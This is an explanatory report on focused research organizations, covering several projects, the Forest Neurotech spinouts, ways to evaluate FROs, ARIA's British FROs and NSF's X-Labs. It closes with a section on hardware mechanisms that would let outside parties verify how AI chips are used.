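The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) works on proteomics, the measurement of the proteins in a biological sample. Researchers usually use a mass spectrometer, which is expensive, so the cost of a study depends heavily on how many samples the instrument can process in a day. Researchers can process more by attaching a chemical tag of a slightly different weight to the proteins in each sample, then mixing the samples and running them together. Software uses the tags to identify which sample each protein came from. Marblestone and Gamick report that PTI's methods let researchers run nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel.

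In his interview with FAS, Marblestone says that FROs have improved the "cost-performance" of proteomics by a factor of 27. Running 27 samples together on one instrument would lower the cost per sample by less than that, because sharing an instrument reduces only some of the costs. If each sample needed $300 of instrument time and $20 of preparation, sharing the instrument time among 27 samples would cut the cost of each from $320 to about $31, roughly a tenfold saving. Rodriques gives 100-times-cheaper proteomics as an example of what an FRO might build, and that would require cheaper preparation too.

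EvE Bio is mapping which drugs act on which proteins. A drug prescribed for its effect on one protein often affects others, which can cause side effects or suggest a new use. Drug companies have good reason to test their own products thoroughly, but little reason to test everyone else's the same way and publish the results. Testing 1,000 drugs against 200 proteins would take 200,000 tests, most of which would find no effect. Academics rarely publish such negative results, yet anyone training software to predict side effects needs them. Marblestone describes the map as the largest of its kind, but for training software it may matter more that every pair went through the same test.

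[C]Worthy models how the ocean responds to attempts to remove carbon dioxide from the air. In one method, ocean alkalinity enhancement, a company adds alkaline material to seawater. The material converts some of the dissolved carbon dioxide into other forms, which lets the water absorb more from the air. This absorption can take months or years, and in some places currents carry the treated water down before it is complete. The company therefore can't simply measure how much carbon its project removed.

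[C]Worthy's global atlas estimates the efficiency of this method in different parts of the ocean. Suppose two companies each add enough material to remove 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide under perfect conditions. If the efficiency is 80 percent at one site and 50 percent at the other, they should sell credits for 800 and 500 tons. Both could sell more credits if the estimate were higher, so buyers need an estimate from someone other than the seller.

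Cultivarium builds tools for unusual microbes. Biologists do most genetic work on a few familiar species, such as *E. coli*, because they often don't know how to get new DNA into the others. A common technique opens pores in the cells with a brief electric pulse, but the right voltage, pulse length, salt concentration and temperature vary between species. Testing every combination of five values for each would take 625 experiments per species. Marblestone lists self-driving laboratories for DNA delivery among the early FROs' results. In these laboratories, robots run a batch of experiments and software uses the results to choose the next. An automated system could make routine a search that might take a student a year for one microbe and lead to a single paper.

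| FRO | Reported result | Outside involvement | A good outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTI | Nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel | Collaborations with academics and contract research companies | Cost per sample and number of proteins detected in a laboratory that didn't develop the method |
| EvE Bio | The largest map of drug-target interactions | Released the data for others to use | Retest a few hundred randomly chosen pairs and count how many agree |
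| [C]Worthy | A global atlas of alkalinity efficiency | The climate data nonprofit CarbonPlan helps package and distribute its models | Compare the models' predictions with measurements at sea |
| Cultivarium | Self-driving laboratories for DNA delivery | Published its methods as preprints | Number of species that other laboratories have modified with its tools |

Convergent's leaders supplied all the results in the table and use them to raise money. PTI's and [C]Worthy's partnerships are encouraging, since a partner has little reason to keep working with a useless tool. But partners also want the project to succeed, so their involvement is weaker evidence than a test by a laboratory with no stake in the outcome.

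All four projects seem to suit the FRO form well. Each has a named product that one team can build, and its users are spread across many institutions that couldn't easily pay for it together. Upkeep is harder, because EvE Bio's map will need new entries as regulators approve new drugs, and [C]Worthy's atlas will need new calculations as ocean models improve. A team with a five-year term can deliver the first edition, but somebody else will have to pay for later ones.

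### The first endings

Marblestone and Gamick wrote in 2025 that they were seeing the first wave of transitions. Late that year, Marblestone told FAS that a few FROs had become new nonprofits and that the first major commercial spinouts would come soon. He didn't name the nonprofits or explain how they would support themselves. A new nonprofit may be a permanent organization with a steady income, or it may be the same team on another grant, which amounts to an extension of the FRO.

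Closing isn't necessarily a failure either. If EvE Bio finished its map and a public archive took over the data, the organization could shut down having done its job. It would be worse for an FRO to survive on new projects while its original tool fell out of use. The best way to judge an ending is to ask whether researchers can still get the tool, whether anyone repairs it, and who pays.

FROs that began five-year terms in 2021 finish them in 2026, while the Lean FRO's term runs until 2028. Forest, founded in 2023, ended its term before its fifth year.

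### Forest Neurotech becomes three organizations

Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest to build a brain-computer interface, a device that lets a computer read or influence brain activity. Forest grew out of research at Caltech. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported a $14 million gift from Eric Schmidt. Convergent Research's *Forest Neurotech* lists three other donors, including Ken Griffin's philanthropic organization.

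Most brain implants record from electrodes that sit next to neurons and reach only a few millimeters into the brain. Forest's device instead sends ultrasound into the brain, where it bounces off moving red blood cells, and the echoes reveal how fast and in which direction the blood is flowing. Active neurons draw more blood, so a map of blood flow shows roughly which parts of the brain are active. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Norman says that ultrasound can reach deep into the brain and still show details as small as 100 microns.

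Ultrasound tracks blood flow, which changes over seconds, while neurons fire in thousandths of a second, so ultrasound alone is better suited to following slow changes than to reading rapid speech. The skull also weakens and distorts the sound, so the Forest 1 device is designed to sit inside the skull, though it doesn't penetrate the brain as electrodes do.

Forest depended on a company from the beginning because its device used Butterfly Network's ultrasound chip. AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech* describes a five-year agreement under which Forest would pay Butterfly $20 million for licenses, chips, services and milestones, including $3.5 million on signing. Butterfly expected further revenue from every unit sold. The $20 million was more than Schmidt's whole gift, though it may still have been a good deal given the months of work it saved. But the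 agreement meant that no outside laboratory could copy the complete device without buying from Butterfly.

Doctors have begun testing the technology on people. In studies with medical centers in Los Angeles, Forest detected brain signals linked to hearing in patients with head injuries, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). A British trial is more independent because a public hospital trust leads it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is giving the trial £6.5 million for 2025 to 2028, according to the University of Plymouth's *Next-generation brain-machine interface for whole-brain input/output*.

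Superinteressante's *Implante usa ultrassom para tratar a depressão* reports that the first test will last two hours for each of 30 patients whose skulls surgeons have already opened, and that its only aim is to check safety. But Aimun Jamjoom, the neurosurgeon in charge, told the University of Plymouth that his team would also look for improvements in depression.

Marblestone told FAS that FROs had put new neural devices into human studies "with unprecedented speed and safety", which presumably refers to Forest. Getting a device into patients within about two years is fast, but the British trial can't establish the safety claim. Even if none of the 30 patients had a serious complication, the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent, and two hours of use provides little evidence about the effects of wearing an implant for years.

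In January 2026, Norman and Aflalo launched Merge Labs with the Caltech professor Mikhail Shapiro, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and two other entrepreneurs. It raised $252 million in its first round from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it invested because brain interfaces will give people a more natural way to use AI.

Accounts differ on how much of Merge came from Forest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Merge began as an internal project at Forest. Core Memory reports that much of Merge's early technology came from Shapiro's laboratory, and that Norman started thinking about a company as Forest's work progressed. The article's writer introduced Norman to Altman around September 2024, less than a year after Forest's launch.

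Merge has a more ambitious design than Forest 1. It wants to add proteins to neurons, probably through gene therapy, to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and Core Memory estimates that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. So Merge still has years of research to do and isn't simply selling a device that donors paid to develop.

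**Bridge Neurotech.** Biederman led Forest's work on a miniature ultrasound imager and founded Bridge in 2026 to build a wearable device that needs no surgery. Constantin (2026) reports in *The pieces are finally in place* that Bridge has raised $13.5 million and is recruiting healthy adults for its first study. Bridge will also use Butterfly's chip. According to BioSpace's *Bridge Neurotech and Butterfly Network Announce Partnership*, Bridge will pay for access and development milestones and has promised to buy hardware.

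**Arbor Neuroscience.** This is the new name of Forest itself. Inside BCI's *Arbor Neuroscience CEO Philip Sabes tells Shanghai BCI symposium* (2026) dates the change to September 2026. Inside BCI is a small trade site and not a strong source, though Infobae also reports the new name and describes Arbor as a nonprofit. Arbor's chief executive is now Philip Sabes, one of Neuralink's founding scientists. He wants to predict how a patient will respond to brain stimulation, so that doctors don't have to try a treatment and wait for the result. That would require recordings from many patients over long periods. A shared dataset of those recordings looks more like a public good than a consumer headset does.

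Forest had a named product, and it needed one engineering team to combine the chip, the device and the software that interprets the images. It got a working device into human studies well within the usual term. Schmidt's gift came when the idea was young, but a little over two years after the launch, investors were willing to put 18 times as much into a single company. Whether the research version of the tool stays in use now depends largely on Arbor.

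### What the companies mean for the public good

Forest promised in an early Business Wire announcement to share its tools, research and discoveries with other scientists. Convergent's profile of Forest describes a growing toolbox that Forest plans to share with neuroscientists and doctors, and lists data standards and better algorithms among the problems it expected to solve.

Convergent's guarantee of free research use should prevent Merge and Bridge from using patents on Forest's inventions to stop a university from studying brain imaging. It does not cover whatever the two companies invent next. A laboratory also still needs a device, which requires a chip from Butterfly. The laboratory may need help from the people who know why an earlier version failed, and the three who knew the most have left.

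The transfer also has benefits. A medical device needs years of trials, and donors who give $14 million to start a project may not give hundreds of millions to finish it. If Merge sells a treatment for depression, patients will be better off even though somebody has to pay for it. Marblestone has told MIT that people should judge FROs partly by whether they produce companies, so he would probably count Merge as a success.

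The Lean FRO shows another way an open tool can help business. Marblestone says that companies worth over a billion dollars have emerged in AI for mathematics partly because of such software. They built their products on Lean, which remains free, and its chief architect still works on it. At Forest, the founders moved to the new companies. FROs that make hardware should expect more trouble keeping their tools available, because someone has to manufacture, test and support a brain imager, while anyone can copy Lean at almost no cost.

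The possibility of a company can also affect a nonprofit before the company exists. A founder who expects to raise venture capital has a reason to delay publishing the best results, or to choose experiments that would impress investors. Core Memory's account gives no sign that Norman did either, but donors can't easily detect such choices. The usual remedy is to agree on rules before anyone has an offer. An FRO could promise, for example, to publish its designs before licensing them, and to keep supplying research devices for a fixed number of years after any spinout.

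The nonprofit should also receive something in return. A 5 percent stake in a company that later became worth $2 billion would be worth $100 million, enough to pay for three typical FROs. Convergent Research could reasonably publish the terms of every such transfer, including any shares or royalties the nonprofit receives. Publication is especially important because Convergent lists the OpenAI Foundation among its donors, and OpenAI has invested in Merge.

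### What outsiders' money and attention can show

Convergent claims that its FROs deliver public goods "that would not be produced any other way." That is a much stronger claim than saying they produce good tools. Marblestone's list of successes for FAS includes datasets, recruits, donors and new industries. The datasets are products, but recruits and donors are resources an FRO uses, and a new industry usually has several causes.

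The most convincing evidence comes from outsiders who risked their own money or reputations. ARIA paid for a trial of Forest's device, venture investors backed its founders, and mathematicians used Lean's tools to check results they cared about. These choices suggest that FROs can make things people want, but they don't show that a university or startup would have failed to make them.

Forest shows how hard it is to know what would have happened without an FRO. Altman had been talking about an external brain interface for at least three years before Merge appeared, according to Core Memory. He and his partners had interviewed many scientists and were looking for something better than existing implants. With that much interest and money, they might have found Shapiro and his ultrasound research without Forest. But Forest's human studies may have persuaded them that ultrasound was worth funding.

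Other groups are working on the same problem. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents what Aleph believes is the most detailed image yet of blood vessels in a living human brain, taken with ultrasound through the skull. Aleph has openly released its software and data. An image of blood vessels isn't yet a record of brain activity, so Aleph's work doesn't replace Forest's, but it shows that another organization could produce an open tool in the same field. Forest may have brought the technology forward by some years, which is valuable, but its supporters can't assume that nobody else would have built it.

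### Forecasting which proposals will succeed

To get better evidence, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) launched a forecasting tournament called "FRO-casting" with Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and scores them once the outcome is known. Convergent supplied proposals for FROs in the life sciences. Anyone could take part for free, and FAS also recruited specialists in the relevant fields.

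The tournament used expected value, which is the probability of success multiplied by the benefit if the project succeeds. Suppose one proposal has a 20 percent chance of producing a benefit worth 100 points, and another has an 80 percent chance of a benefit worth 20. Their expected values are 20 and 16, so the riskier project is slightly better. An ordinary review panel might reject it because most members expect it to fail. Asking about the probability and the benefit separately also shows what reviewers disagree about. Two reviewers may give a proposal the same low score, one because it seems impossible and the other because it seems easy but pointless.

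FAS hoped the forecasts would help government agencies choose projects, give founders useful criticism, and teach researchers something about scientific review. Alice Wu, one of the organizers, wanted a way for agencies to back ambitious research without spending public money recklessly.

Forecasting the results of FRO proposals is a good idea, but forecasters get feedback only when a question resolves, and the benefits of a research tool may take ten years to appear. A prediction that a team will hit a target by year three resolves sooner, but only if someone funds the team. If donors choose the proposals with the best forecasts, nobody learns whether the low-rated ones would have done better than predicted.

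A perfect forecasting record would help a funder tell strong FRO proposals from weak ones, but even that wouldn't show that an FRO was the right organization for the work. For that, each proposal would need a second forecast of the chance that someone else will deliver an equivalent tool by the same date if no FRO exists. If forecasters gave a project a 50 percent chance with an FRO and a 20 percent chance without one, the FRO would add 30 percentage points. If they gave another project 90 percent with an FRO and 80 percent without one, that project would be more likely to succeed, but the FRO would add only 10 points.

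### Why a dozen cases can't settle it

There are too few FROs to estimate their success rate precisely. If eight of the first twelve succeeded, the true rate for such projects could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 90 percent. If five of twelve similar university projects succeeded, the FROs would look better, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favor about one time in five even if the two forms were equally good.

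The choice of projects creates a more serious difficulty. Convergent looks for unusually able founders, important tools and interested donors. Such projects might do well in many settings, so a high success rate could mostly reflect good selection rather than the FRO form. The bias could also run the other way, because Convergent rejects work that existing institutions could do. Its projects may therefore be harder, and a decent success rate for FROs might look poor beside that of ordinary grants.

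People also disagree about what success means. The tests Marblestone described to MIT include the tools an FRO produces, the companies it creates, its partnerships and any lasting initiative that grows out of it. Each is a reasonable sign of value, but together they allow almost any ending except closure to count as a success. Forest has already produced a device, two companies and a renamed nonprofit, so it passes several of these tests whether or not neuroscientists ever use the shared toolbox it promised. An evaluator should ask each FRO to choose its main measure at launch, as E11 Bio did with its hundredfold reduction in cost.

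Most reports of FROs' results also come from the FROs themselves. Organizations publicize their best results first, so a reader who sees only those will overestimate how well the average project is going.

### A fair comparison

The useful comparison is between FROs and other ways of organizing the kind of project proponents recommend them for, with the same budget. Comparing FROs with all of science would be unfair. Even the FAS interview includes the caution that they aren't better than other mechanisms in general.

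A public funder could make that comparison with a lottery. If reviewers found 40 proposals good enough to support but the agency could afford only 20, it could choose 20 at random and follow all 40 for ten years. Some of the rejected founders would start companies, some would find a university, and others would give up. Their results would give a direct estimate of how the winners would have done without the money. This would test whether funding an FRO makes a difference, but to test whether the form itself matters, the agency would also have to offer some teams the same money to do the work inside a university or national laboratory. Some founders would refuse, which would complicate the comparison, but their reasons would be informative.

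Evaluators should then measure the same things for every project:

- how long the team took to produce a version that outsiders could use;
- what the tool costs in a laboratory that had no part in building it;
- how many independent groups use it two years after the original funding ends;
- who maintains it, and on what terms companies and academics can get it;
- when another group produced something equivalent.

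The last of these matters because an FRO often makes a tool available sooner than it otherwise would have been. Suppose a tool saves scientists $20 million a year and costs $33 million to develop, the average for Convergent's FROs. If nobody else would have built it for another three years, the FRO has saved them $60 million and was well worth the money. If a company would have released a free equivalent one year later, the same tool has saved only $20 million, less than it cost.

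Convergent could start on a version of this now for very little money. With the founders' permission, it could publish a list of the proposals that its staff liked but no donor would fund, and report every few years on which ones somebody else had built. The comparison would be imperfect, because donors may have passed over the weaker projects.

The Gap Map is another starting point because it records what Convergent believed was missing in April 2025. In 2030, an outside researcher could check which of the specific tools it describes exist, who made them and whether anyone can use them. Convergent's counterfactual claim would look much stronger if companies and universities had filled few of the gaps that FROs left alone. If they had filled most of them, donors should ask for better evidence before funding another FRO.

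## Government-backed versions in Britain and the United States

Private donors paid for the first FROs, and Marblestone and Gamick think the rest will need government money. Britain and the United States are now trying this. Britain's ARIA had Convergent find and train founders, then funded two FROs itself. NSF designed its own program, X-Labs, which has much in common with the FRO model but is meant to end differently, with private investors taking over the technology.

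### From 90 proposals to two organizations

ARIA concentrates its money on "opportunity spaces", areas of research it considers important and underexplored. In October 2024 it chose nine outside organizations from almost 200 applicants to help turn research in those areas into companies and other lasting institutions. One of them, Convergent, was given the task of finding out whether FROs could work in Britain.

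Convergent set up a residency for founders. *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026) reports that the open call drew over 90 proposals within weeks. Five teams spent six months turning their ideas into full plans, then presented them at London's National Theatre in December 2025. ARIA chose two for anchor funding, and they launched as FROs on April 21, 2026. According to Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner*, the plan had apparently been to launch only one.

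Shah, who works for ARIA, takes the number of proposals as a sign of immense demand. The number also fits Kalil's explanation of why scientists rarely have such plans ready, since dozens of them wrote one as soon as a credible funder asked. But nobody has published an assessment of how many of the 90 proposals would have made good FROs.

The British teams in the residency also knew from the start who might fund them, whereas Convergent's American founders usually write a short proposal and wait to see whether any donor is interested. In return, the British teams had to fit ARIA's opportunity spaces, and ARIA's program directors helped judge them. This is close to the open call with dedicated funding that Rodriques wanted, although one funder still chose the eligible subjects according to its own priorities.

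### Meridial and Echo Labs

Meridial received an initial £14 million to build a microscope system that tracks synapses in living animals. E11's method requires dead tissue, so it can map each brain only once. Researchers using it to test whether a drug prevents synapse loss have to compare treated animals with untreated ones, and some of the differences they find will come from natural variation between the animals. With Meridial's system, they could examine the same mouse before and after treatment.

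The project has a named product that needs specialists in optics, biology and software to work together. It is less clear that investors would decline to fund it, because Convergent Research's *Meridial* lists improving the development of drugs for brain disorders as an aim, and drug companies can afford to pay for that. Meridial might therefore sell services to companies while academics use the same system at a lower price.

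Echo Labs received an initial £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. Its chief executive, Kaja Wasik, says ecologists collect fragmented observations and have no shared system for combining them. The organization plans to build one from environmental data, models and software, and hopes that governments and financial firms, as well as scientists, will use its forecasts.

Many people would benefit from such forecasts without paying for them, which suits an FRO. But the product is still vague. In the launch announcement, Convergent Research compares the goal to the shared measurements that made weather predictable, but a weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, while a prediction that a wetland will collapse within ten years may take ten years to check. Echo Labs would be easier to judge if it named one type of ecosystem, one measurement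 and an accuracy it expects to reach by a certain date.

Both awards are small for FROs, which usually receive $20 million to $50 million. At $1.35 to the pound, Meridial's award is about $19 million and Echo Labs's is about $9.5 million. At $350,000 per person-year, Meridial could employ 11 people for five years and Echo Labs could employ five. British salaries are lower, so both should be able to employ more people than that, but Echo Labs in particular will probably need other funders before it finishes.

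### The teams that missed out

Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* lists a team working on "hardware for trustworthy AI" among the other finalists. It was the only one of the five teams focused on the trustworthiness of AI. The announcement of the two winners doesn't discuss the other teams, and Shah doesn't explain the choice. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the idea suits an FRO, especially since the team had already been chosen over more than 85 other applicants. ARIA does fund AI safety work through a separate program, Safeguarded AI.

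All five teams had the same training and reached the same stage, so an outsider could learn something by checking in 2031 whether anyone has built what the other three proposed.

Britain also has a nonprofit FRO, Bind Research, that didn't come from the residency. It works on disordered proteins. Chemists usually design a drug to fit a pocket on a protein's surface, but disordered proteins have no fixed shape, which makes them difficult targets. A general method for finding drugs that bind to them would be useful to many laboratories and could be valuable to drug companies, so Bind will have to decide what to give away and what to license.

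### How X-Labs began

The American program takes its name from a proposal by the Institute for Progress. Watney's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* proposed that NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy fund at least 20 independent research organizations at $10 million to $50 million a year each. Awards would last seven years, and agencies could renew no more than 70 percent of them.

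Watney proposed three types of award for these organizations, and a fourth for planning:

- X01 would support institutes for basic science, chosen for their people and free to follow their own questions.
- X02 would support teams that build tools, datasets or methods to remove a particular bottleneck, much as FROs do.
- X03 would support organizations that find and fund other projects. Convergent is one of the models.
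- X04 would give new teams $1 million to $3 million to develop a plan.

NSF asked for public comments on the program, then called Tech Labs, in December 2025. In May 2026 it renamed the program X-Labs and announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years. The program is closest to X02, with a planning phase that resembles X04, and has no equivalent of X03. Its rules exclude most X01 institutes because they pursue several lines of research without one defined mission.

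NSF's plan is also smaller, averaging $150 million a year compared with $200 million to $1 billion for Watney's 20 organizations. However, other agencies may add to it. A July 2026 report recommended more organizations like X-Labs, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), and under a budget memorandum issued with the report, agencies are to carry out its recommendations.

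### What an X-Lab gets and what it must do

NSF divides each award into phases. Phase 0 provides up to $1.5 million for nine to twelve months, while the team writes its plans and sets up its organization. NSF then decides whether to fund Phase 1, which lasts two to three years. NSF (2026) told applicants in a webinar to expect $10 million to $50 million a year in Phase 1. After another review, the best teams can enter a further phase on similar terms.

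A lab that completes all three phases would last about five to seven years, like an FRO, but would cost between $41.5 million and $301.5 million. The $1.5 billion would pay for 36 labs at the lowest price and fewer than five at the highest. Convergent's average FRO costs about $6.6 million a year over five years, so even the cheapest X-Lab would spend faster. At $350,000 per person-year, $10 million a year pays for 29 people and $50 million for 143. X-Labs could therefore take on projects too large for most donors, but NSF has no obvious place for a team of twelve that needs $4 million a year.

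By Phase 1, NSF requires a lab to control its own spending, hiring, research plans and intellectual property, and to be able to make decisions "in days not weeks". The lab can't share a board with a parent institution, and its leaders must normally work there full time. NSF doesn't require a particular legal form, so a lab can be a nonprofit or a company, and it can stay attached to a university that agrees to these conditions.

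Universities are interested in hosting X-Labs. Each can lead at most two proposals per topic, so the University of Colorado's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* invites professors to compete internally for those places. Its form for the quantum topic includes a question about why the university should host the lab during Phase 0. If many universities accept NSF's conditions, X-Labs will weaken one of the main arguments for FROs, that such teams need to work outside universities, because NSF's rules will have let them work inside.

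NSF pays teams mostly for completing measurable technical milestones, with smaller payments for quarterly reports to provide some regular income. This protects taxpayers better than paying everything in advance. Unlike Convergent, NSF doesn't sit on the board of the lab it is judging. Teams can renegotiate milestones, and NSF expects even good teams to miss some.

Late payment could still hurt a small organization. Suppose a lab of 30 people spends $875,000 a month and gets three-quarters of its income from payments for technical milestones. If an important result arrives four months late, the lab has to find about $2.6 million to keep everyone employed. A company might borrow that from its investors, while a nonprofit would need a patient donor. NSF could reduce this problem by splitting the largest milestones into several smaller payments.

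### Topics, and the wait for winners

NSF has chosen five topics so far. It announced the last three in September 2026 and has since changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in the title of one of them.

| Topic | Example of what NSF wants | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging | Sensors that follow activity across a whole brain, cell by cell | Proposals closed July 13, 2026 |
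| Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics | Components that carry quantum information between systems | Proposals closed July 24, 2026 |
| Super Intelligence for Physical Systems | Robots that adapt when they lose their connection | Proposals due January 7, 2027 |
| From Sequence to Function | Proteins and genomes designed to behave predictably | Proposals due February 8, 2027 |
| Computation at the Limit of Physics | Computing that wastes far less energy than today's chips | Call published in November 2026 |

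NSF planned to start Phase 0 for the imaging teams in November 2026 and for the quantum teams in December. As of November 23, NSF's page on the initiative listed no winners. The first full-scale labs are due to start in August and September 2027, so there won't be evidence about X-Labs' results for several years.

None of the five topics is about alignment or formal verification. The imaging topic wouldn't cover a proof assistant such as Lean, because NSF's *Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging* excludes software that isn't part of an instrument. The topic on physical systems covers robots and sensors, but NSF will reject proposals that merely connect a language model to an off-the-shelf robot, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call*. A team could propose a way to make robots safer, but would have to present it as a new capability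 that many kinds of robots could use.

E11's barcodes would fit the imaging topic much better. Marblestone and Payne's plan to map five brains also falls within the price range, at $30 million a year. However, the plan would mainly produce datasets, and NSF wants its labs to deliver more than that. NSF asked the public for further topics until October 30, 2026, so supporters of verification have had a chance to suggest one.

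### Should private investors be the goal?

NSF says in its announcement that X-Labs will develop technology into "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment", whereas the FRO was proposed for work that investors neglect. This apparent conflict is partly a matter of timing. NSF won't fund a technology that already attracts substantial private money, and it wants prototypes that industry isn't paying for. An X-Lab should therefore begin with technology that investors won't fund and develop it until they will.

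Forest's technology followed roughly that path, moving from donor funding to venture investment. NSF can't maintain every successful tool forever, so a company with paying customers is one way to keep a tool in use. Raising money from investors is also a test that a team can't easily pass by rewriting its milestones.

Founders aren't always good at predicting what investors will want, either. Shah describes a researcher who was convinced their idea was "not venture-backable" when they joined another ARIA-backed program, run by the venture firm Fifty Years. The program helped the researcher change the pitch, and they have since raised over £1 million. The funder chose this one favorable case, and the new pitch may have changed the project too. Still, it suggests that some proposals for public goods are really startups whose founders need advice.

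NSF has to choose proposals before anyone knows how they will turn out, and reviewers looking for a future business will tend to prefer tools that somebody can sell. The hypothetical dataset from the start of this report would save laboratories $60 million but earn its owner only $5 million. A team could finish it on time, give it to hundreds of users and still have nothing to interest an investor. Watney's X02 awards explicitly included open datasets, whereas NSF's rules treat papers and datasets as traditional outputs that a lab must go beyond.

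This could miss work like the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists had been filling for decades before developers used it to train AI models that predict the structure of proteins. NSF lists those models among the platform technologies it hopes to match. Companies now use them to design drugs, but few investors would have paid for the archive.

The goal could also affect how openly a lab works. NSF wants each lab to make its technology "widely accessible", but lets the lab write its own plan for doing so. A team hoping to raise money may prefer to keep its best designs private. Convergent's promise of free research use is firmer, and NSF could copy it while still letting labs charge companies.

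NSF's aim seems reasonable for microscopes and quantum components, because a manufacturer will have to make and support them anyway. It is a poor fit for datasets, proof assistants and other shared tools that cost little to copy. These tools will still depend mainly on philanthropy, and Convergent raises about $80 million a year, roughly half of NSF's average commitment. NSF could support them by adding a topic in which success means having many outside users and a permanent host, without having to attract investors.

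NSF's "experimental hypothesis" is that independent full-time teams will produce breakthroughs faster. In October 2026 it announced that it is setting up an Office of Metascience to study new ways of funding research, which would be a natural place to test that hypothesis.

### Contractors that sell engineering to researchers

ARIA also supports frontier research contractors, which have paying customers from the beginning. They sell specialized engineering to researchers who can't do it in their own laboratories. Renaissance Philanthropy runs a program, first tested with ARIA, to help founders start these contractors, and several ARIA-funded teams are now building them.

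Amodo Design, another of ARIA's partners, shows why researchers might want this. Its engineers support 32 ARIA-funded teams with jobs such as building sensors for extreme environments and equipment for clinical tests. For a robot dexterity project, they developed special hardware that ARIA says saved six to twelve months.

A contractor is much less likely than an FRO to build something nobody uses, because its customers ask for what it builds. It also doesn't need an end date, so its engineers can take what they learned on one project to the next. If three laboratories need an unusual instrument, hiring a contractor makes far more sense than creating a $33 million organization.

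The arrangement works less well when hundreds of laboratories need the same thing. Each customer pays for a version that suits its own experiment, and none has much reason to pay for a manual, years of repairs or a design that others can copy. The researchers also need money to hire the contractor. ARIA can provide it for its own teams, but a typical NSF grant of $200,000 wouldn't buy much engineering. A funder could get some of the benefits of both forms by paying a contractor to build one shared version and publish the design, though somebody would still have to maintain it after the contract ended.

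## Hardware that lets outsiders check how AI chips are used

A finalist in ARIA's residency wanted to build hardware for trustworthy AI. Such hardware is meant for cases where two parties make a promise and neither can check that the other is keeping it. For example, two countries might agree not to train AI models above a certain size, but refuse to let foreign inspectors read their models, training data or code. Counting chips wouldn't show whether they were complying, because a developer with its own data center could claim that 80 percent of its chips were answering users' questions and 20 percent were training a model, when all of them were working on one enormous training run.

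A hardware-enabled guarantee is a mechanism in or around AI chips that lets an outside party check how they are used. Developers need huge numbers of these chips, called accelerators, and few companies make them, so the chips are a natural place to check. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, argued that governments can impose safety rules only if they are confident that nobody can flout them. ARIA then commissioned a three-part report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works out how to build the mechanism. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that the technology would be most distinctive in agreements between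 countries, which may have no intermediary they both trust.

### The processor, the enclosure and the rules

The central component is a guarantee processor, a small computer beside or inside the accelerator. It checks the accelerator's activity against a set of rules and issues a certificate signed with a secret key. The certificate might state that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about the model. Because the processor is much simpler than an accelerator, its designers could publish the whole design without giving away the chipmaker's secrets. A government that distrusts the hardware could then scan randomly chosen processors to check that they match the published design.

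Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the processor on the path that data must take into and out of the accelerator, an arrangement they call an interlock. An outside team could probably do this most easily at the network card, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the data center. Operators can already replace this card with another manufacturer's, as Amazon does. The card has access to the data that chips send across the network and can also read the accelerator's memory.

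The developer's software would declare each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the guarantee processor would recalculate a random sample to catch false declarations. The designers want the processor to have about 1/192 of the power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If it rechecked one operation in 192, a developer who falsified a single operation would almost certainly go undetected, but one who falsified 1,000 would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. A training run that broke the rules would need far more than 1,000 false declarations.

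An enclosure protects the hardware from drilling and probing. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which is enough for checking what a chip has already done. It can't enforce a promise about future use, because the owner could openly break the enclosure and keep using the chip. A tamper-responsive enclosure would disable the chip when it detected tampering, for example when a break in a fine wire mesh changed the mesh's electrical resistance. One way to disable the chip is to discharge large capacitors into its circuits.

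The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and allow for repairs. A single enclosure around a rack of 72 chips would be easier to design than 72 small ones. But if each chip had a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, there would be about an even chance of at least one failure in the rack, and technicians couldn't replace the failed chip without breaking the seal. Operators could install spare chips instead, at some cost.

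The system is "flexible" because its rules can change. The processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it, such as three countries out of five. An owner might decline to install a stricter rule, so chips could also require a license that expires and specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If licenses lasted three months, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

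### Counting computation across several chips

Regulators have used the computation that goes into a model as a rough indication of what it can do. They measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Petrie and Aarne assume that an interlock can count the FLOPs on its own chip. It is harder to add up the work of thousands of chips that keep exchanging results, and they propose the following method:

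1. The operator switches every chip off and on to erase earlier results. Each interlock gives its chip a new identity and a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log that lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving interlock copies any chips missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

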